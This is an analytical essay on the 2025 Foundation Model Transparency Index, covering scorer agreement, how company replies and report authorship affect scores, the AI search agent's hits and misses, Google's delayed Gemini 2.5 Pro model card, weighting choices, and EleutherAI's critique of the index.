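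κ = (0.894 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517) = 0.78

A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Researchers often describe values between 0.61 and 0.80 as substantial agreement, although the cut-offs are only a convention.

The kappa of 0.78 is a rough estimate, because Wan and colleagues do not publish how often each scorer awarded a point. The final mean is also probably too high for estimating chance agreement, because the scorers worked before the companies replied, and the replies raised the average score by 9.71 points. If the mean was about 31% before the replies, chance agreement was about 57% and kappa about 0.75.

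*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the figures for the first two editions. The kappas in the table are estimates based on each edition's final mean.

| Edition | Decisions | Disagreements | Agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.68 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 0.70 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.78 |

The team began asking companies for reports in 2024, partly to make scoring less subjective, since scorers have less to interpret when a company answers an indicator directly. Agreement between scorers barely changed that year. It rose in 2025, after the team had rewritten the notes and added example disclosures, even though the team again wrote almost half of the reports itself. The clearer instructions are therefore a more likely cause of the improvement than the company reports.

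Some of the agreement is also easy to reach. Amazon acknowledges that it does not publicly disclose information for 33 of the 100 indicators, Google acknowledges the same for 30, and Anthropic says the information is proprietary for 27. Scorers rarely have reason to disagree on such entries. If a developer had 30 of them and an average number of disagreements, all on the other 70 entries, the scorers would disagree on about 15% of those 70.

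Another scorer might have decided several points differently in Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic. Anthropic says it used several methods to clean and filter its training data, "including deduplication and classification". The scorers withheld the point for processing methods partly because the word "including" leaves it unclear whether the list is complete.

Two neighbouring entries on data from users are harder to reconcile. The scorers withheld the point for naming the sources of this data because Anthropic did not make clear which of its products were involved. They awarded the point for telling users about the practice, on the understanding that the opt-out Anthropic described covers all the sources. A stricter scorer could object that nobody can confirm this without knowing the sources.

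Colleagues who designed the indicators together probably share such understandings, but an outsider might not. The 2024 paper raised the possibility of using scorers from outside the research team to make the results more reproducible. In 2025 both scorers still came from the team, so they probably agreed with each other more often (89.4%) than outside scorers would agree with them.

### How much could a total change?

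The 138 disagreements average 10.6 per developer. If a new pair of scorers accepted every undisputed score but in effect tossed a coin for each disputed one, a developer's total would have a standard deviation of √(10.6 × 0.25), or about 1.6 points. The standard deviation of the gap between two developers would be about 2.3 points, so a gap of less than about five points could easily result from the choice of scorers.

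On this estimate, IBM's 23-point lead over Writer is large enough that another scorer would still rank IBM higher. The order of Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32) and Meta (31) is much less certain, since each is within four points of the next. The true uncertainty may be larger, because outside scorers might also dispute entries the team agreed on.

### What companies change when they reply

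Companies gained roughly one point for every two entries they updated in their replies (9.71 points for 18.9 entries, on average). Some of these changes correct errors, such as when a company points to a page that was already public but the scorer overlooked. Others reflect new disclosure, when a company first publishes a fact in its reply. The score should rise in that case too, but the first score was not a mistake. A company may also just explain existing information in a way that fits the notes better.

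The published average combines all three, so it does not show how accurate the first scores were. The 2024 edition counted new information separately, over the whole process. That information was worth an average of 14.2 points per developer, about a quarter of that year's mean score.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in". For example, Anthropic said that the details of its payments for licensed data were proprietary, and the scorers refused the point because it did not say that a contract required secrecy. IBM had earned the same point by citing such a contract. If Anthropic's contracts also forbid disclosure, it could have earned the point by adding one sentence to say so, without revealing any payment.

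The replies probably also correct more missing points than undeserved ones, because a company has little reason to report a point it got by mistake. The team adjusted a few scores to make its criteria consistent across companies, which could have removed some undeserved points. Readers would have to find any others in the published reports.

In the first edition, according to Stanford CRFM, all ten developers responded to their draft scores and eight contested some of them. Of the six companies whose reports the team wrote in 2025, Wan and colleagues say Anthropic and DeepSeek engaged at this stage.

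### Who writes the report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, while the six whose reports the team wrote average 25. The table gives the share of available points each group earned.

| Points | Reports by companies | Reports by the team |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 indicators | 54% | 25% |
| Eight release indicators | 79% | 58% |
| Six inherently public indicators | 76% | 58% |
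| Risk thresholds | 7 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Versioning protocol | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Change log | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |

Wan and colleagues' main explanation is that a company can include information the team could not have found, such as its organisation chart. This matters most for the upstream indicators, which cover the data and computing power that go into a model. On 59% of these, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones.

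The other explanation is that companies that decline to write a report are also less open in general. To test this, the paper compares the groups on six indicators that a developer can satisfy only by making something public that the team could have found:

- code for training and running the model
- open weights
- the change log
- terms of use
- the intermediate tokens a model produces before its answer
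- documentation for responsible use

Companies that wrote their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of these six points, and the others earned 3.5. The second group does seem less open, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores. Both explanations are probably partly right.

The test is weaker than you would expect from six indicators. Every developer earned the points for the change log and terms of use, so neither adds to the gap between the groups. Only IBM released its code, and the groups differ little on open weights. Subtracting these four from the averages leaves two indicators that account for nearly 80% of the gap. All seven companies that wrote reports must have earned both points, while the other six earned seven of a possible 12. For one of the two, documentation for responsible use, the team still has to find the right pages and judge whether they are good enough.

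Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic lost five points and Mistral lost 37, while the seven companies that wrote reports in both years lost an average of about two. This fits the idea that companies score lower when the team writes their report, but two companies are too few to establish it. Mistral also changed its flagship from an open model to a closed one and stopped disclosing anything in the upstream domain. Anthropic's small loss may partly reflect its extensive contact with the team after the first scores.

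This problem has grown as fewer companies take part. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

### What the search agent found and missed

The AI agent that helped with the team's six reports ran on Anthropic's Claude 4. The team gave it each indicator's definition, notes and example. The agent could run up to ten web searches per indicator and extract text from PDFs, where developers put much of their technical detail. The team limited the agent, and itself, to official sources, such as a company's website and its GitHub and Hugging Face pages.

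The agent returned the evidence it found, what was missing, a score, a confidence level and a justification. The team used the evidence and explanations but not the scores, and compared the results with those of its own search. The table shows the average number of indicators per company on which one search found more than the other.

| Domain | Agent missed information the team found | Agent found information the team missed |
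|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34 indicators) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model (30) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream (36) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All (100) | 8 | 13 |

The agent was best at finding downstream information, which is often scattered over many pages. The team did better on upstream information. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because finding it requires a close reading of a few documents. For Mistral, the agent added information on 17 indicators and missed it on six. For Alibaba, it added information on 16 indicators and missed it on 16.

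These figures show that without the agent, the team's human search would have missed some of the available information on about 13 of every 100 entries. That information may not have changed the scores, and the paper does not report how many points depended on the agent. The comparison also cannot reveal information that both searches missed.

The agent also returned false positives, which the team's searches mostly avoided. These were passages that looked relevant but did not address the indicator. For instance, a page on how long a company keeps customers' data might look like an answer to a question about training data. Wan and colleagues say that spotting such mistakes often took deep expertise, so someone who ran the agent without expert checks could award a developer points it had not earned.

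### Ties between the team and the companies

Besides Stanford's partnerships with Google and IBM and Kevin Klyman's move to Google, the paper declares several older ties:

- Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011–12 and a consultant to Microsoft from 2018 to 2023. He co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models in the cloud, and is still affiliated with it.
- Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020.
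- Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024.

The other four members of the team, including Rishi Bommasani, declare no affiliation with any company in the index. Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

The scores show no clear sign of favouritism. IBM, a partner, has the highest score in the index's history, but Google, the other partner, scored close to the mean, and Meta scored below it. IBM's points are also among the easier to check, since it usually states the facts in its report instead of linking to other documents. There could still be a small bias in borderline cases, which only scorers without such ties could test.

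The declaration covers people and institutions, so it does not mention that the search agent runs on a model made by Anthropic, one of the six companies the agent searched. For Anthropic, the agent added information on 13 indicators, which was the average, and missed information on nine, one more than average.

### How safe are the three points?

If the two scorers disagreed at the average rate, they would have differed on about four of the 39 entries for the three items. The paper does not identify the disputed entries, but AI21's risk thresholds and Mistral's versioning protocol are likely candidates.

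Kappa would be little help in checking the change log scores. If both scorers gave the point to all 13 developers, chance agreement would be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. If one scorer denied the point to one developer, the two would agree on 12 of 13 entries, but chance agreement would also be 12 in 13, so kappa would be 0. Plain agreement is the better measure for an item that nearly everyone passes.

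The final result for risk thresholds is somewhat uncertain. Wan and colleagues write that seven developers disclose them, but eight receive the point in the published reports. The figure of seven may predate late changes to the scores, as may the lower totals for Anthropic and Meta in one passage. The published reports are the better source because they include the reason for each point.

Companies that wrote their own reports earned 19 of 21 possible points on these three items, and the others earned nine of 18, even though the evidence is mostly public, which should make it less important who wrote the report. Reports not written by the company did earn points on each item. One reason for the gap is that a company can publish something new in its own report, as Writer did with its thresholds.

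The team could also have missed a page. The agent added information on about 13% of the model indicators, so a human search alone might have left about two of the 18 entries in the team-written reports incomplete. Combining the human and agent searches reduced this risk, but a zero in a team-written report is still less certain than a zero in a company's own report.

SaferAI's findings support three of the five zeros for risk thresholds, because its researchers found no safety framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. The zero for xAI may be partly due to timing. The FMTI team prepared its reports in May and June 2025, but xAI didn't publish the framework that SaferAI later scored until August, when the first round of FMTI scoring was ending.

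## What does a point fail to show, and does scoring improve disclosure?

A point for risk thresholds, versioning or a change log shows that a developer published something that fits the notes, but not whether the statement is true, whether the threshold is low enough to be safe or whether the developer keeps its promises. In its paper on the first edition, Stanford CRFM gives the example that a developer would earn the point for wages if it disclosed paying data workers one cent an hour, but not if it paid $20 an hour and kept this private.

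The team also accepts only a company's own publications as evidence, partly because media reports could bias the results. This keeps rumours out of the scores, but also excludes most evidence of broken promises, because companies rarely publish it themselves.

### Google's late model card

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship in the 2025 index, shows how far a developer's practice can differ from its promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks.

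*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares these promises with what Google did. The table also draws on PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and *Open Letter Background Information*. PauseAI campaigns to hold Google to its commitments, so it is not a neutral source.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free, with no information on safety testing |
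| 2 April | Told reporters that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Explained that it had published no card because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | Published a model card of six pages |
| 28 April | Added a mention of external testers to the card, without naming them |
| 29 August | Stated that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the testers |

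Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that he saw two possible explanations for the missing test results. Google might have released its most powerful model before it finished testing, or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of holding back the results until the full release. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once per model family, along with separate reports on dangerous capabilities.

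Google has a reasonable defence on timing, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from the White House pledge set no deadline. Google's argument that the release was experimental is weaker, since anyone could use the model and the company was already advertising it as its most capable.

The Seoul promise is harder to evade. Reporters asked Google whether the British or American government had tested the model, and it did not answer. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025) reports that the lawmakers objected to both this silence and the "minimal" card. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK institute had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5.

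### How the index scored Google

Google's point for risk thresholds does not reflect any of this, because the indicator asks for published thresholds and Google had published its Critical Capability Levels. For the first three weeks, though, the public had no published results to compare with those levels. Google later reported that the model had not reached any of the levels it tested. Google would have earned the same point under either of Bankston's explanations.

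Google also earned the point for disclosing its release stages. In the passage that Wan and colleagues quote, Google says its approach "may start with testing internally", then move to trusted testers outside the company and then to a small share of users. Google could release a model in another way without contradicting this description, because the description only says what "may" happen.

Other indicators relate more closely to what Google did. To earn the point for "risks evaluation", a developer must test its model's risks before release and publish the results at the same time as the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it. Wan and colleagues don't explain why Google missed it, so the late card may not have been the reason. Google also missed the point awarded to developers that name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks.

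Google earned seven of the eight points on release but only one of the five on risks. Together, the two scores give a fairly accurate impression of a company that explains its procedures well and its test results badly. The index can therefore reveal some gaps between policy and practice, but not through the threshold point alone.

### A public threshold and a missing result

Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-4o, and found its risks below the level that would prevent a release. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o but published no new results, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had crossed a threshold.

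OpenAI's threshold point was still correct because, under the notes, a developer has to disclose its thresholds but not where every model stands relative to them. The index scored o3, for which OpenAI did publish a safety report, so a customer who used GPT-4.1 and relied on the score would have been relying on evidence about a different model.

The best reply to this objection is that a published promise gives critics something to check. Lawmakers could accuse Google of breaking its promise only because they could read it. If a company keeps its thresholds private, outsiders can't tell whether it ignores them.

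This reply holds only if someone will check and has the power to act. The index's 2023 paper acknowledges this in a passage that EleutherAI quotes, which says that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or governments pressure them. It cites, among other works, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which is about the limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. In Google's case, journalists, campaigners and lawmakers all applied pressure, but a developer with fewer users might not get that attention.

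### When the weights change the ranking

A developer earns one point each for disclosing when it would hold back a dangerous model and for publishing its terms of use. Most people would consider the first disclosure more important, but giving it more weight changes the order of two developers only in certain cases.

DeepSeek has 32 points and Meta has 31. Both have terms of use and a change log, and neither earned the versioning point. Meta earned the point for risk thresholds and DeepSeek did not. If thresholds were worth *w* points instead of one, and everything else stayed the same, the totals would be:

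- DeepSeek: 32
- Meta: 30 + *w*

DeepSeek leads by a point when *w* is 1. The two tie when *w* is 2, and Meta leads 33 to 32 when *w* is 3. Someone who thinks a risk threshold is worth three times as much as terms of use should therefore rank Meta higher.

The same calculation works for any pair of developers. Extra weight on an item helps the lower-ranked developer catch up only if that developer has the point and the other doesn't. The weight needed for a tie is one more than the gap between their totals.

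| Higher total | Lower total | Item that only the lower one earned | Weight that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (32) | Meta (31) | Risk thresholds | 2 |
| Amazon (39) | OpenAI (35) | Versioning | 5 |
| DeepSeek (32) | Alibaba (26) | Versioning | 7 |
| Anthropic (46) | Google (41) | None of the three | None |

A weight of two or three for risk thresholds is easy to defend, but a weight above seven for versioning is harder to defend unless the reader is a business whose product depends on a fixed model. Giving the change log more weight would never change the ranking, because every developer earned that point.

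Wan and colleagues also publish an average that weights items differently. They average each developer's percentages on 15 large topics, so every topic counts equally however many items it has. An item on release, which has eight items, therefore counts one and a half times as much as an item on data acquisition, which has 12. With the same disclosures, Meta (37%) then overtakes DeepSeek (33%), and Amazon (42%) overtakes Google (40%).

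Adding up points also allows what specialists in composite indices call compensation. A developer that says nothing about its risk thresholds can make up the lost points by disclosing its model's numerical precision. The total is the same, but a buyer worried about dangerous capabilities would not accept one disclosure in place of the other.

The main argument for equal weights is that nobody has a better set that everyone would accept. A hospital that builds a product on a model might care most about versioning, while a regulator might care most about thresholds. Equal weights are also simple, and they spare the team arguments with companies that want more weight on the items they do well on. The team publishes every score, so readers can apply their own weights. The OECD and the European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) advises compilers to test how far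 their results depend on such choices, as the calculations above do on a small scale.

However, most readers will see only the summary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that foundation model transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". Someone who read only that sentence would not learn that the FMTI team had replaced or rewritten 91 of the 100 indicators between the two rounds of scoring.

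### EleutherAI's critique

Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron (2023) objected to the whole idea of a checklist in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which EleutherAI published on its blog in the month the index's first edition came out. Nathan Lambert, introducing the critique separately, defined transparency as "openness in good faith", a standard that a company could fail even with a high score.

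The critics first argue that the index does not distinguish a model from the service a company builds around it. Researchers create a model once, document it in a paper and let others download it. A company maintains a hosted service as a product, with customers, terms of service and rules about who can use it. Many of the index's questions make sense only for a service.

Their main example is BLOOMZ, an open model from a large research collaboration. The index marked it down for not disclosing how many people it affected, which its creators could not know without monitoring everyone who had downloaded it. The critics rescored BLOOMZ at 85%, in a year when the highest official score was 54%. They disclosed an interest in the result, since they had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that had. They also corrected their first version, which had overlooked the point that the index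 gives for open weights.

In this argument, the index's creators told the critics that the index did reward open weights, because releasing them helps a developer earn six points, including those for a versioning protocol, a change log and a deprecation policy. EleutherAI replied that OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of the six.

EleutherAI is right that these items don't reward openness. In 2025, three of the five open developers and four of the eight closed ones earned the versioning point. The items are still worth having, because the developer of a closed model can change it without asking customers, who therefore need the information more. The critics' objection is stronger for a research model that its creators never update, because there are no changes to log.

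Their second argument is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A company could hire staff to write a document for every item on the list without changing anything else. EleutherAI called this "a mostly pay-to-win game" and predicted it would favour large companies.

The critics also argued that writing about the possible harms of a model is not transparency. They compared it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which might be a good thing to do but reveals nothing about the company. The comparison works well for a general list of risks but less well for risk thresholds, because the notes require a developer to disclose what would lead it to block, delay or change a release. This is information about the company's own decisions, and outsiders usually can't get it any other way.

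### What the 2025 rewrite answered

The FMTI team had already listed several of these weaknesses in its 2023 paper. It warned that companies could use transparency to avoid stricter regulation and could game the index by sharing minor details on easy items. It also admitted that its scoring was generous, since scorers usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point. EleutherAI complained that the team had raised these problems but done nothing about them.

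The 2025 edition deals with some of them. Lambert was one of three outside researchers who reviewed its indicators, though this does not imply endorsement.

| Objection in 2023 | Position in 2025 | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| The index treats research projects like commercial products | It scores only companies and describes itself as a measure of companies | Mostly |
| Scorers overlook facts in research papers | The team searches papers, and an AI agent reads PDFs | Mostly |
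| Developers that rent computers may not know their energy use | They can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know | Yes |
| Several items cover the same topic | The team merged items on harms, limitations and trustworthiness, but still scores an evaluation and its reproducibility separately | Partly |
| The team doesn't publish how much scores change after companies reply | It publishes averages | Partly |
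| Disagreements between scorers should appear as error bars | It publishes the overall rate of agreement but no error bars | No |
| Open weights and access to data earn only three points | They earn two | No |
| No reliable method can detect text written by AI, so the index shouldn't ask for one | The item on detection is still there | No |

The team answered the first objection mainly by narrowing its claims. EleutherAI had written that if the index was meant to evaluate services, it should say so. Wan and colleagues now call it a tool for measuring the transparency of AI companies, and they exclude non-profit and academic developers. This is fairer to projects like BLOOMZ, but the index no longer measures the kind of openness the critics care about most.

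The prediction that large companies would win has not come true so far. In the published totals, the six established technology companies average 41 points and the seven startups average 40. Without IBM, the established companies average 30. Writer and AI21 Labs both scored far above Google, Amazon and Meta, which could afford to hire many more people to write reports. At least among companies, willingness to disclose seems to matter more than money.

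The 2025 notes also make one kind of gaming harder. In 2023 the scorers gave points to developers that explicitly said they did not share information about an item. Now a developer that refuses because the information is commercially sensitive normally gets no points, as happened when Anthropic gave this answer for 27 indicators. Risk thresholds are a partial exception, because a developer can still earn that point by stating that it uses none. That statement is more useful than the older kind of admission because it describes how the company works.

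### Answers written to fit the example

Wan and colleagues found that after the team supplied example disclosures in 2025, companies' answers became more alike and addressed the requirements more directly. They say almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the example.

The team may have wanted this, since 13 answers are easier to compare if they all cover the same points in the same order. IBM's entry on risk thresholds is only two sentences long, while readers have to search a long policy to find the same facts for other companies. If IBM learned to write such an entry from the examples, then the examples helped readers.

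A company could copy an example disclosure without following the practice it describes. How serious this problem is depends on how much the company risks by breaking its promise. If a developer copies the example on versioning and promises six months' notice before it withdraws a model, but gives only one month, every affected customer will know. A developer that copies the example on risk thresholds takes a much smaller risk, because the promise applies only if a model reaches the threshold, and the developer usually runs the test itself.

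Writer's four thresholds, which it had not published when it launched Palmyra X5, are the hardest to judge. There are three possible explanations:

- Writer already used the four thresholds internally, and the index led it to publish them.
- Writer had no such thresholds, and the index led it to adopt some.
- Writer wrote them to earn the point and does not use them.

The first two explanations would be real successes for the index and the third would be an example of Goodhart's law, but all three produce the same entry and score. A later edition could help tell them apart. If Writer published its next model's results against the four limits, or reported that it had delayed a release because of one, the third explanation would become much less likely.

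### Evidence that scoring changes what companies publish

The best evidence that scoring improves disclosure comes from the 2024 edition, when companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. According to Wan and colleagues, every company also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. New information accounted for roughly half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha. Companies also set up internal processes to prepare their reports.

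The companies made these disclosures in documents they wrote for the index, so it was clearly the occasion for them. The disclosures also fit Stanford CRFM's 2023 explanation of how the index might work. CRFM believed that some companies were silent on certain subjects because nobody there had considered whether to disclose them, rather than because disclosure conflicted with profits or safety. A list of 100 questions is an easy way to get companies to consider it.

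The new information was concentrated in human labour, computing power and usage policies. Several companies merely clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. More valuably, several revealed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used to train their flagship models. None of these areas covers risk thresholds, versioning or change logs.

A second piece of evidence concerns the security of model weights, which matters because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their weights. By the end of 2024, 5 of them (31%) had published something about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 developers (62%) earned the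 point for disclosing their security measures.

Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that companies made for the index. This is probably true of some companies, but the two percentages don't measure how large the effect was. The studies cover different groups of companies at different times and may not require the same amount of detail. Anthropic is one of the eight companies, and the FMTI team wrote Anthropic's report from public sources, so its disclosure may have had nothing to do with the index. The studies are also not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

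### Evidence that the effect is weak

Companies have become less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted wrote a report (74%), and in 2025 only 7 of 23 did (30%). All seven had also taken part in 2024, so half of that year's group did not return and no new company joined. Part of the fall could reflect the longer list, which included Chinese developers for the first time.

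One company declined because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. That reason is odd because the three highest scorers also sell to other businesses.

The team's rules may encourage a company to refuse if it expects a poor result and doesn't think the team will write its report for it. When xAI did not submit a report, the team wrote one and gave the company 14 points, but it gave no score to Microsoft, Apple or Nvidia when they declined.

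The largest developers also show little sign of competing for a high score. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covers finished between fourth and ninth, with 31 to 46 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If so, the index might discourage the worst secrecy without making companies much more open. But similar companies could get similar scores for other reasons, such as facing the same copyright lawsuits and guarding the same trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

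Some of the gains have not lasted. About half of AI21 Labs' 2024 points came from new information. That year it disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure. Meta said it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its earlier model. For Llama 4, it gave the chip type and total hours of use, but not the number of chips.

The record on the three release items is mixed too. Writer published risk thresholds that had not been public before, but Amazon disclosed less about versioning than it had in 2024. Mistral published its fuller list of model versions after missing the versioning point, but it may have made the list for its customers regardless of the score.

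### Why the effect of scoring is hard to isolate

To measure the index's effect, a researcher would need to know what the same companies would have published without it. The FMTI has no comparison group, because the team doesn't collect the same information on companies it leaves out. The companies that write reports also volunteered to do so, and may have been planning to disclose more anyway.

The method has also changed with every edition, so a rise or fall in the totals reflects changes in both what companies disclosed and what the scorers counted. Nine indicators stayed the same in all three editions, and six companies appeared in all three. Comparing those 54 company-indicator pairs across editions would be fairer, but it would cover only a small part of the index. Wan and colleagues give examples of how scores on the nine indicators changed, but no total.

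Other pressures were growing at the same time, especially on risk thresholds. Governments asked for safety frameworks in voluntary agreements, then began to require them by law. When Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, Wan and colleagues linked it to the EU's Code of Practice, which lists the same danger, rather than to their own index. For versioning, the pressure comes from business customers, who need to know when a model will change. This may be why IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all earned the versioning point.

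The index may also have had an effect that doesn't show up in company scores. Lawmakers drew on the 2023 edition when they wrote the AI Act's transparency rules. If a company disclosed more because of the Act, the index would deserve some of the credit, but a researcher comparing the effects of the index and the law would credit only the law.

The team could test whether announcing indicators increases disclosure by writing 20 new ones, choosing ten at random to announce and keeping the other ten private. A year later, it could score the same 13 developers on all 20, using only what they had made public. Each group would then have 130 entries. Suppose satisfactory entries rose from 40 to 60 for the announced indicators and from 40 to 50 for the private ones. The announcement would account for about ten of the 20 extra disclosures in the first group, and other pressures would account for the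 rest.

The result would still be uncertain with so few companies, because a single company that decided to answer everything, as IBM nearly did in 2025, could produce most of the difference. The team would also have to keep part of a transparency index secret for a year.
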